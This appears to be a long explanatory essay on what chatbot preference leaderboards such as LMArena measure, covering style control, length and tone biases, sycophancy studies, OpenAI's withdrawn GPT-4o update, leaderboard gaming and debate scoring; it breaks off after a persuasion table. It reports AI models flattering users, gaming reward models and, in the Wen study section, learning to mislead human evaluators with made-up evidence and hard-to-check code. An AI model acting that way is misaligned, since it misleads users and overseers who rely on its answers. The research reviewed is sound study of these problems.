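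LMSYS made the case for measuring preference in a presentation that called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" for language models. LMArena argued that because preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex", everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress. Its *FAQ* says the best evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". Arena defends voters who reward good presentation, since a chatbot has to communicate well, though it worries that style can hide errors. It also points out that a model could score perfectly on factuality by refusing to say anything informative, which voters punish and a fact-checker doesn't.

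Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that preference leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users". They cite the fact that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, but this is little evidence that the answers changed anyone's mind. Popularity seems the better word, because users can prefer an answer without being persuaded by it. For example, a tenant who picks the firmer of two letters asking for her money back already believed that she should get it.

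The weak point in Arena's case is that people vote before they know how an answer will turn out. This doesn't matter for a poem, since readers know whether they like it once they have read it, but the tenant's satisfaction with her letter depends on what the landlord does next. Her vote is a prediction of how happy she will be with the letter later, and she may be bad at predicting legal disputes. The landlord has no vote, so an unfair accusation that pleases her doesn't count against the letter. The more an answer's value depends on later events or on other people, the less reliably the asker's first reaction measures good judgment.

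Arena now lets readers of its text and search leaderboards combine votes with factual accuracy. When the factuality option is on, accuracy gets a default weight of 25% and votes get the rest. Arena considers this enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while respecting "nuances of human preference". That weight may suit a general-purpose chatbot, but someone choosing a model for legal questions would have good reason to raise it, and most of the models voters now favour would then lose points.

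## How style, length and flattery move votes

Arena can also estimate how much of a model's score comes from presentation, which is one part of its appeal, and subtract that.

### Style control

In the summer of 2024, Arena users asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* answered that length and formatting had affected the ranking.

Its method, style control, begins by counting four things in each answer: the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), headers, list items and bold phrases. For each feature, the two answers get a relative difference:

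z = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescales z so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical gap. Finally, it adds the four differences to the Bradley–Terry formula, each with its own coefficient g:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

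The same maximum likelihood search finds both the strengths and the coefficients. It can separate length from strength because no model always writes at the same length. If models tend to win more often when they write more than usual, the coefficient for length is positive. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone, which estimates how they would do if all answers looked alike.

LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249. Suppose a wordy model wins 60% of its votes against a terse one, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. Its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which means a difference in strength of 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), or 70 points on Arena's scale. Length accounts for 0.249 of this, or 43 points. The wordy model keeps a lead of 27 points, so it should win 54% of votes when the answers are equally long. If its answers were two standard deviations longer,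 length would account for 86 points, and the terse model would lead by 16 points with equally long answers.

The adjustment changed the 2024 rankings below the very top. Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. Arena has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025.

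Scale AI found a similar preference for longer answers on its own platform. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, which Scale AI suspects is because they take the delay as a sign of careful thought.

### A test with ten new chatbots

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer look at what remains after style control. Ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same raw language model into a chatbot. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the chatbots blind, along with a version trained by the model's maker, NVIDIA.

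The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which the visitor picked a winner and the lengths differed. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues based the ratings on 795 votes, because they left out matches in which the chatbots could search the web. Style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten chatbots from 365 points to 208, a reduction of a little over two fifths. It also erased the lead NVIDIA's model had over the best of the ten, which GPT-6 Astra had trained, leaving the two level.

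Chatbots that typically wrote longer answers still tended to get higher ratings after style control, though the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.72. With only ten chatbots, that small drop means little, but the remaining correlation is probably real because it exceeds about 0.65, the level at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The chatbot in last place, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained, shows one likely reason. Half of its answers were shorter than 473 characters, about the length of a short paragraph, and a fifth were under 150. It came last even after style control gave it 91 extra points. Visitors often asked for analysis, explanations or advice, and a one-sentence reply probably leaves out something they needed.

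Huang and colleagues ran a second round after the agents had seen their votes and had three more days to train. One agent had concluded that length was "the only lever". The coefficients changed a lot between the rounds, and neither set was very similar to Arena's.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
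| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Some of this is noise. The first round's interval for length runs from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes both zero and Arena's value. But the interval for lists, 0.12 to 0.49, lies well above Arena's 0.031. The effect of lists on votes varies between arenas, so each arena has to estimate it from its own voters and contestants.

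The coefficients also depend on which features the analyst includes. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length. Omitting any other feature can distort the remaining coefficients in the same way, and none of these regressions includes a measure of substance.

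### What length stands for

One of the tenant's two letters to her landlord may be longer because it repeats itself, or because it mentions her photographs, the date she moved out and the sum she is owed. Style control subtracts the same number of points for the extra length in either case. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better.

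Adjusting for length can make a ranking worse. Suppose voters cared only about substance, so that their ranking was perfect, and substance and length had a correlation of 0.5 across models. Removing everything length could predict would leave only 83% of pairs of models in the right order. If voters liked length for its own sake, the same adjustment would improve the ranking, but the votes would look alike in both cases.

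Scale AI's correction for loading time carries the same risk. It moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from second place to seventh. The drop was justified if voters were responding to the wait itself, but the reasoning that caused the wait may also have improved some answers. Scale AI found that thinking versions did better on the harder prompts.

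In the first round of RSI Arena, controlling for style did not make the ranking agree better with tests that have right answers. The correlation between the chatbots' ratings and their progress on 12 capability benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. In the second round it rose from 0.19 to 0.30 with style control, but ten chatbots are too few to draw a conclusion from that rise. Style control may still be worth having, since it stops a developer from gaining points by adding bullet points, but these results give no sign that the adjusted ratings measure ability better.

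### Padding the same answer

An experimenter can isolate the effect of style, which a vote count cannot do, by changing an answer's style while keeping its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, vaguer or more flattering. They then had the model rewrite each answer again to remove the added feature, so that both versions being compared were the model's rewrites. In their example of jargon, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

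For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The team compared the majority's choices with those of seven preference models, which are AI systems that predict or imitate human choices between answers. Developers use these models to train and judge chatbots. Four were reward models, which score each answer for use in training, and three were general chatbots acting as judges.

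On average across the five features, people slightly disfavoured answers with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). The preference models contradicted the human majority in 39% of cases. Reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. They did best on lists, which people also liked. When the rewriting added flattery, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, as if indifferent to it, while the chatbot judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

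In these results, people did not favour padding when the content stayed the same, which suggests that much of the advantage longer answers have in arenas comes from what they contain, or seem to contain. But most of the questions were single sentences, and paid raters may read more closely than people casually trying out chatbots. Even so, an organiser who replaces human voters with a language model should expect more padding and flattery among the winners.

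The preference models may have learned these preferences from human choices. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These choices may have been reasonable, since the answer with technical terms may also have been the more expert one. But a model trained on them can learn to favor technical terms even where they don't indicate expertise.

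### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who notice such a bias often subtract it from the score they train on, much as style control does on a leaderboard. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens next. They trained a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, to raise its score from a reward model, and charged it for length:

corrected score = score − λ × (tokens / 100)

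With no length penalty (λ = 0), training did not change the chatbot's accuracy or the confidence it expressed. With λ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have thought the penalty had worked.

A reward model has several weaknesses at once, and training pushes a chatbot to exploit whichever of them still raises its score. When longer answers could no longer raise the score, sounding certain became relatively more effective. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

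They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or did harm, even if someone knows the true quality of every answer in the set. This is because the change appears in the answers the chatbot writes after training, which aren't in the set. They found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected score, then checking the new answers for correctness and for shifts in length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user where correction or doubt was called for).

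Style control changes a ranking without changing any answers, so it cannot cause substitution by itself. The danger arises once developers train for the corrected ranking. They could then also use the list of four controlled features to identify uncontrolled ones that still earn points.

### Tone

Arena's staff suspected early on that adjusting for four style features was not enough. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone. A language model graded each answer's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their matches against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised the drier Claude 3.7.

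Tone mattered much less than length when the regression included both. The largest coefficient for tone was less than a fifth of the one for length. Emojis made almost no difference. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this was probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

Tone is also hard to separate from content. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a reply to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot said this had never happened and called the question nonsense, which is curt but correct. A friendlier chatbot might have played along. Whether that would be a fault depends on whether the user was right, and counting words or emojis can't determine that.

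### Grading agreement against the facts

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, because agreeing is often the right response, for example when a user's statement is true. The group, most of them at Meta, grade each answer in two steps.

A language model first labels the claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable. For example, "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable, and "Remote work is more productive" is contested. The grader then scores the answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit endorsement). Endorsement counts as inappropriate agreement when the claim is invalid, but not when it is valid.

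One of their test cases involves another tenant, whose landlord ignored black mould for six months. Her daughter developed breathing problems, so she plans to open several accounts and destroy his ratings online. The sycophantic answer sympathises and tells her she is just sharing what happened. The better answer also sympathises, but distinguishes an honest warning from fake reviews, and suggests one detailed review with documents and a report to the housing authorities. The grader agreed with human labels 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of test cases.

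Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three collections of human choices: Chatbot Arena's votes, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Anthropic built HH-RLHF by asking crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study how values differ, people in five countries each chose among four answers. The team calculated a margin for each collection, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

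| Claim in the user's message | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Raters favour agreeable answers, but the overall margins are small. In Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is deserved, because it also appears when the user's claim is valid, and a voter who picks the more agreeable answer in those cases may simply be picking the accurate one. A common explanation of sycophantic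 chatbots is that people vote for answers that tell them they are right, which teaches the models to flatter. If that were the whole explanation, the preference should be strong in all three collections and clearest when the user is wrong.

The Arena column still counts against treating its votes as a measure of judgment. Arena's largest margin in the table is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, where a wise adviser would most need to disagree. Its margin also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Both findings are reasonably consistent with the idea that flattery wins votes, at least for this kind of question.

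The +23.4 figure may not be very precise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group of more than 100 comparisons, and if this group was only slightly larger than that, the margin could be off by about 13 points either way, though it would still be above zero. The margins are also raw differences, so if agreeable answers tend to be longer or warmer, length or warmth explains part of the margin. A language model also decided which moral claims were invalid.

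### Who is asked, and what they are asked

A general human taste for agreement does not easily explain the split on invalid moral claims, from +23.4 in Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to the raters' roles. Arena voters choose the answer they personally like, usually to their own question. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister and blamed her for it is then judging answers about their own conduct. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only pretended to be the user, and the project behind Community Alignment may have led its raters to think about values.

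This reading is plausible, but the three collections also differ in their questions, answers and participants. A cleaner test would show the same pairs of answers to several groups and change only the instructions. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged flattery aimed at somebody else's opinion and were indifferent to it, which slightly supports this reading. If it is right, an organiser could make votes a better sign of judgment with very little effort, by having people other than the questioner vote or by asking voters which answer gives the better advice.

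Wording also matters when language models act as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking schemes for desirable qualities. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small chatbot on 20 such schemes, and on 20 that favoured the opposite qualities. Training on the first 20 produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the second 20. They had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and qualities picked at random had effects in both directions. The gap shows that a kind-sounding criterion can reward flattery, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

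A ranking may also understate how much a chatbot flatters people who use it every day. Adding a short user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. An anonymous match would not capture this effect if the models know nothing about the voter.

### Advice to people in the wrong

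In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly studied how flattering advice affects the person who receives it. They first gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of every post had behaved badly, but the chatbots on average took the writer's side in 51% of them.

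In the experiments that followed, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. People who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the two experiments with imagined disputes. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

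They still rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. Many called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". People thought less of a reply when they were told it came from an AI, but this did not weaken its effect on them.

Flattery is a problem for any contest in which the person who asked the question also votes. Voters are supposed to judge the answers against a standard, but a flattering answer changes that standard. An answer that makes voters surer they were right also gives them a reason to think well of the adviser who gave it. Such flattery is popular, and it also persuades people to hold their existing beliefs more firmly.

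Unlike voters in an arena, each participant in the experiments saw only one version, so nobody chose between the flattering reply and the critical one. If they had seen both, some people might have noticed that the critical reply considered the other person's side, which the flattering ones were less likely to mention. The experiments also had no neutral reply, and a mostly American crowd decided who counted as "wrong". Participants who only imagined the dispute favoured the flattering reply at least as much as those who had lived through one, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were also imagining, barely favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. This pattern doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people like flattery most when their own conduct is at issue.

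### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Among other changes, it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before release, it gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers shown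 side by side, and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response.

This was close to a preference arena whose votes informed a real decision, and the votes were a worse guide than the hunches of a few people who knew how the model was supposed to behave. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it rests on OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, the company made several changes at once, and the testers had complained about tone and style without naming sycophancy. Feedback from users over the first weekend also helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong. Users may have judged the model better after using it for a few days than when rating single answers.

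OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It has now committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions suggest problems with the model's behaviour, even when users who try the model prefer it.

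## What happens to a ranking when developers compete for it

OpenAI tuned its withdrawn update partly to its own users' ratings. On a public leaderboard, developers also have rivals to beat, and the sceptic claims that once contestants train to win, features other than judgment come to decide the order. A developer can raise a model's rank without improving the model's judgment. It can enter many versions and publish the luckiest, train the model to suit voters' tastes, or interfere with the vote. More votes reduce the effect of luck, but they don't reduce the advantage of a model that suits voters' tastes.

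### Publishing the luckiest entry

Suppose a developer enters several equally good versions of a model, waits for the votes and publishes only the version with the highest score. Each score is the model's true strength plus a chance error, so the published score will on average be

true strength + c × standard error

Here c is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, where N is the number of versions. It is 0 for one version, about 0.56 for two, 1.5 for ten, 2 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra versions.

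A model that wins about half its matches has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points on Arena's scale after n votes. After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 10 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 13. Messing (2026) got similar results from Arena's data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. With 27 versions, he estimated a gain of 45 points when a typical model had 163 votes, and 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch.

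Ten points change a win rate by less than two percentage points, which a user would hardly notice, but they matter more to a model's rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That is a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. When Hays and colleagues simulated votes from Arena's published scores, some models rose seven or more places after their developer entered a single duplicate.

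Hays and colleagues propose that each developer should rank its own entries in advance, and that no entry should score higher than one its developer ranked above it. A duplicate then can't beat the developer's top choice by luck, so entering duplicates gains nothing. But a developer who misjudges its own models will lower a good one's score. The researchers therefore suggest a version that applies the rule only when the models' margins of error overlap.

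### The dispute over private testing

Developers test many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of 2 million Arena matches, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google. These counts are approximate because the team identified each model's maker by asking the model. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 versions then published one, which ranked second.

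Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to get too few matches. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the study's claims.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | In simulations, about 100 points with ten versions in one passage and about 50 with 20 in another | The simulation used an arbitrary spread; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes |
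| Two identical entries | Scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise |
| Who can test privately | A few favoured developers, under an unstated policy | Any developer, as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024; Cohere tested nine models in early 2025 |
| Share of matches | Proprietary models got 61.4% of the data | Open models got 40.9%; the best models appear more often to improve the user experience |
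| Training on Arena data | More than doubled a model's win rate on a test called Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it says nothing about human votes |

LMArena is right that the identical entries' scores differed only by chance. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 12 would be typical and one of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who publishes the higher score takes advantage of this noise.

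LMArena's figure for open models' share of matches is close to that of Singh and colleagues. The estimate of about 9% that LMArena disputed covered only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues attribute another 29.7% to models whose developers publish the weights but not everything else, for a total of 38.6%. They also found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of matches, while Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. Extra matches make a score more precise and give the developer more training data, but they don't raise the score by themselves.

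The arithmetic and Messing's estimates both support LMArena on the size of the gain from luck. Hays and colleagues also agree that the bias disappears if the published score uses only votes cast after release. At the time, however, LMArena announced a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. The best of 27 equally good versions would then have started about 16 points too high, and another 2,000 votes would only have halved the error. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

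Versions of a model are rarely equal, though. When Singh and colleagues entered two candidate versions of another Cohere model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If the versions really differed in how much voters liked them, new votes wouldn't remove the whole gap. LMArena considers testing several versions a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is true if the aim is to please voters, but a developer looking for good judgment may be choosing the version that flatters most skilfully.

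In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) complained that Arena had ignored this selective publication in its first replies. He asked for a note beside each top model with the number of versions its developer had tested and their scores. Readers could then estimate how much luck had contributed and see whether the whole family of models did well or only one version.

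### Training for the voters

The best-known misleading entry is Llama 4. In April 2025, soon after its launch, it emerged that the Llama 4 model ranked high on Arena was not the one Meta had released to the public. Anyone who chose the public model because of that ranking was relying on votes for a different one. We can't tell from this case how much of the score came from style, but an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that lost points when Arena adjusted for style and tone. Even with 27 versions, luck alone would probably explain only 10 to 16 points.

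Developers can also train directly on Arena's conversations. Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed about the same (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the prompts, since 7.3% of those that Arena sent to Cohere in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. The model may also have become better at open-ended conversation, which MMLU doesn't test. LMArena fairly objects that no people voted, so the experiment is weak evidence about how far a developer could climb on the real leaderboard.

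Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators and questions whose right answers the researchers knew. They trained another small model, Llama 2 7B, to score highly on a reward model built from Arena votes. Llama had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. People experienced in close reading then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right.

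After the model was trained, these evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted its answer 70% of the time, up from 47%. Two other experiments gave similar results.

| Training target | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
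|---|---|---|
| Reward model built from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reward model built from untimed ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passing two simple tests of a computer program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers in the third experiment had ten minutes and could run the code, but they made more mistakes on the trained model's programs despite spending slightly longer on them. Wen and colleagues found that these programs were harder to read and often passed every check an evaluator thought of. In the reading task, the trained model contradicted itself less and made up more convincing evidence, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

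When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval, and that training a model to win doesn't have to make its errors more persuasive. But the time limits were strict, and the model may have had little chance to improve its answers in the reading task, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and Llama 2 normally handles only about 4,000 at once.

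Both models are very old, and the later evidence is less direct. Neither OpenAI's withdrawn update nor the length-penalty experiment shows how often people accept a current model's mistakes, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

### Interfering with the vote

Fleisig and colleagues studied how dishonest voters or developers could change a ranking, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Individual tactics raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination of tactics raised one by 45. These are the largest effects, and many models moved much less.

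The tactics work because Bradley–Terry scores, like a Borda count, let matches between other models change a model's rank. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

The team never tried to change a live ranking, so they showed only that manipulation is possible. Their tests of votes and prompts used up to 10,000 manipulated entries, a tenth of the dataset, and they found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. They put Arena's text leaderboard at more than 5 million votes, so a tenth would be more than 500,000. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as the one for search, are more vulnerable.

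Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified accounts, checks for voters whose choices consistently help one model, and limits on similar entries. They also suggest giving different kinds of question equal weight, so that nobody can tilt the ranking by submitting many questions of one kind. Another defence gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this weighting, the largest gain from adding irrelevant entries in their test fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

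Even when everyone is honest, first place can depend on a handful of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. In both, the second-placed model had unexpectedly lost to a model ranked below 40th.

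The finding is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers chose the two most influential votes they could find, and removing two at random would almost never change which model ranked first. The two leaders were also versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so a user would have lost little by choosing either. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team. MT-bench, on which experts compared six models using 80 prepared questions, was much more robust, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert evaluators and better questions explain the difference, though a wider gap between the top models would have the same effect.

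### What two years of competition did to the scores

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracked 422 models from 59 organisations on Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 onwards, the leader's margin over the tenth-placed model shrank by 53%, and its margin over the 50th by 66%. A small advantage, whether from luck or an appealing style, is therefore likely to move a model up more places than it did in 2024.

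Developers improved most where they were behind. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding or creative writing, its next release tended to gain an additional 4.8 points. Some still kept distinctive strengths. Cohere, for example, did consistently better in creative writing than its overall score would predict. Raman and colleagues don't claim the leaderboard caused these trends. Developers were also competing for customers, so they would have wanted to fix their weaknesses anyway.

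Scores based on votes can't show whether the improvements were in substance or appeal. Arena's factuality audit is more informative because it also measured accuracy, which rose far less consistently than preference scores. This partly supports the sceptic, but it doesn't show that irrelevant features now dominate, because answers may have become more useful in ways that Arena didn't check.

In the mathematical model that Raman and colleagues use, developers divide their effort according to how much the contest rewards each ability and how easily they can improve it. Giving accuracy more weight would lead them to work harder on it, provided they cared about the reweighted ranking. Arena's factuality option may have little such effect if developers still compete mainly for first place in the ordinary vote.

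## What debate tournaments measure

Unlike a preference arena, a debate gives an opponent the job of pointing out what is wrong with an answer, and she is likely to lose if she does it badly. If weak arguments tend to fail under criticism, debating could make it harder to win by charm alone. Whether the winners also have better judgment depends partly on what counts as winning.

### Three ways to score a debate

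Suppose two teams debate whether a bypass will reduce traffic in a town centre. Before the debate, 40 of 100 listeners think it will, and afterwards 55 do. The judge still gives the win to the team that opposed the bypass, because it answered more of the other side's points. The town then builds the bypass, and traffic falls. The team that supported the bypass persuaded listeners and was right about traffic, but lost the debate.

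Researchers have scored debates by the change in attitudes, the ballot, and whether the judge ends up with the correct answer. Only the last measure depends on the truth, and it requires a question whose answer somebody already knows. It also scores the whole exchange, so a correct answer from the judge shows that the debate was informative but doesn't establish that the winning debater would have found the answer alone.

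### Winning for either side

In championship debating, teams draw their sides by lot, and judges vote for the most persuasive team, whichever side it argues. The draw is fair to the teams, but it removes a large part of judgment from the contest, because debaters never have to decide which side is right.

A little algebra shows how far a debating record can depart from the truth. Take questions that have a correct answer, and let t be the share of debates a team wins when it draws the correct side and f the share it wins with the wrong side. If it draws each side half the time, then

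team's win rate = (t + f) / 2

judges' accuracy in its debates = 1/2 + (t − f) / 2

A debate team can have a better record than another even though judges reach the correct verdict less often in its debates. Suppose two teams each argue the correct side in half their debates. The first wins 90% of the time with either side, so its judges are right only half the time. The second wins 95% of the time with the correct side and 35% with the wrong one, so it wins 65% of its debates overall, but its judges are right 80% of the time. Nobody can calculate separate win rates for correct and wrong sides for real championship teams, since most of their motions concern policies or values and have no agreed answer.

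Irving, Christiano and Amodei note in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that competitive debaters also lose credit for leaving any of their opponents' arguments unanswered. This gives teams a reason to make many arguments, including some they think are weak.

Good debaters need some judgment, because they have to see the best objection to their own case and guess which considerations will matter to an informed listener. A strong record is therefore probably some evidence that a debater can analyse an issue, but very little evidence about which side she would take if she were free to choose.

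### A tournament for persuaders

A contest scored by attitude change selects directly for persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 1,154 people from a sample chosen to represent the British public. Over four elimination rounds, the competitors held 9,475 text chats with strangers and tried to win them over to a stance on a British policy issue. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each chat, and the competitors with the largest estimated effects advanced.

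Roughly the top tenth then joined a larger experiment, along with 132 people who had not been in any contest and 56 elite debaters. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Later experiments also included professional fundraisers and 43 of the original debaters, who had since spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that beat them.

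| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

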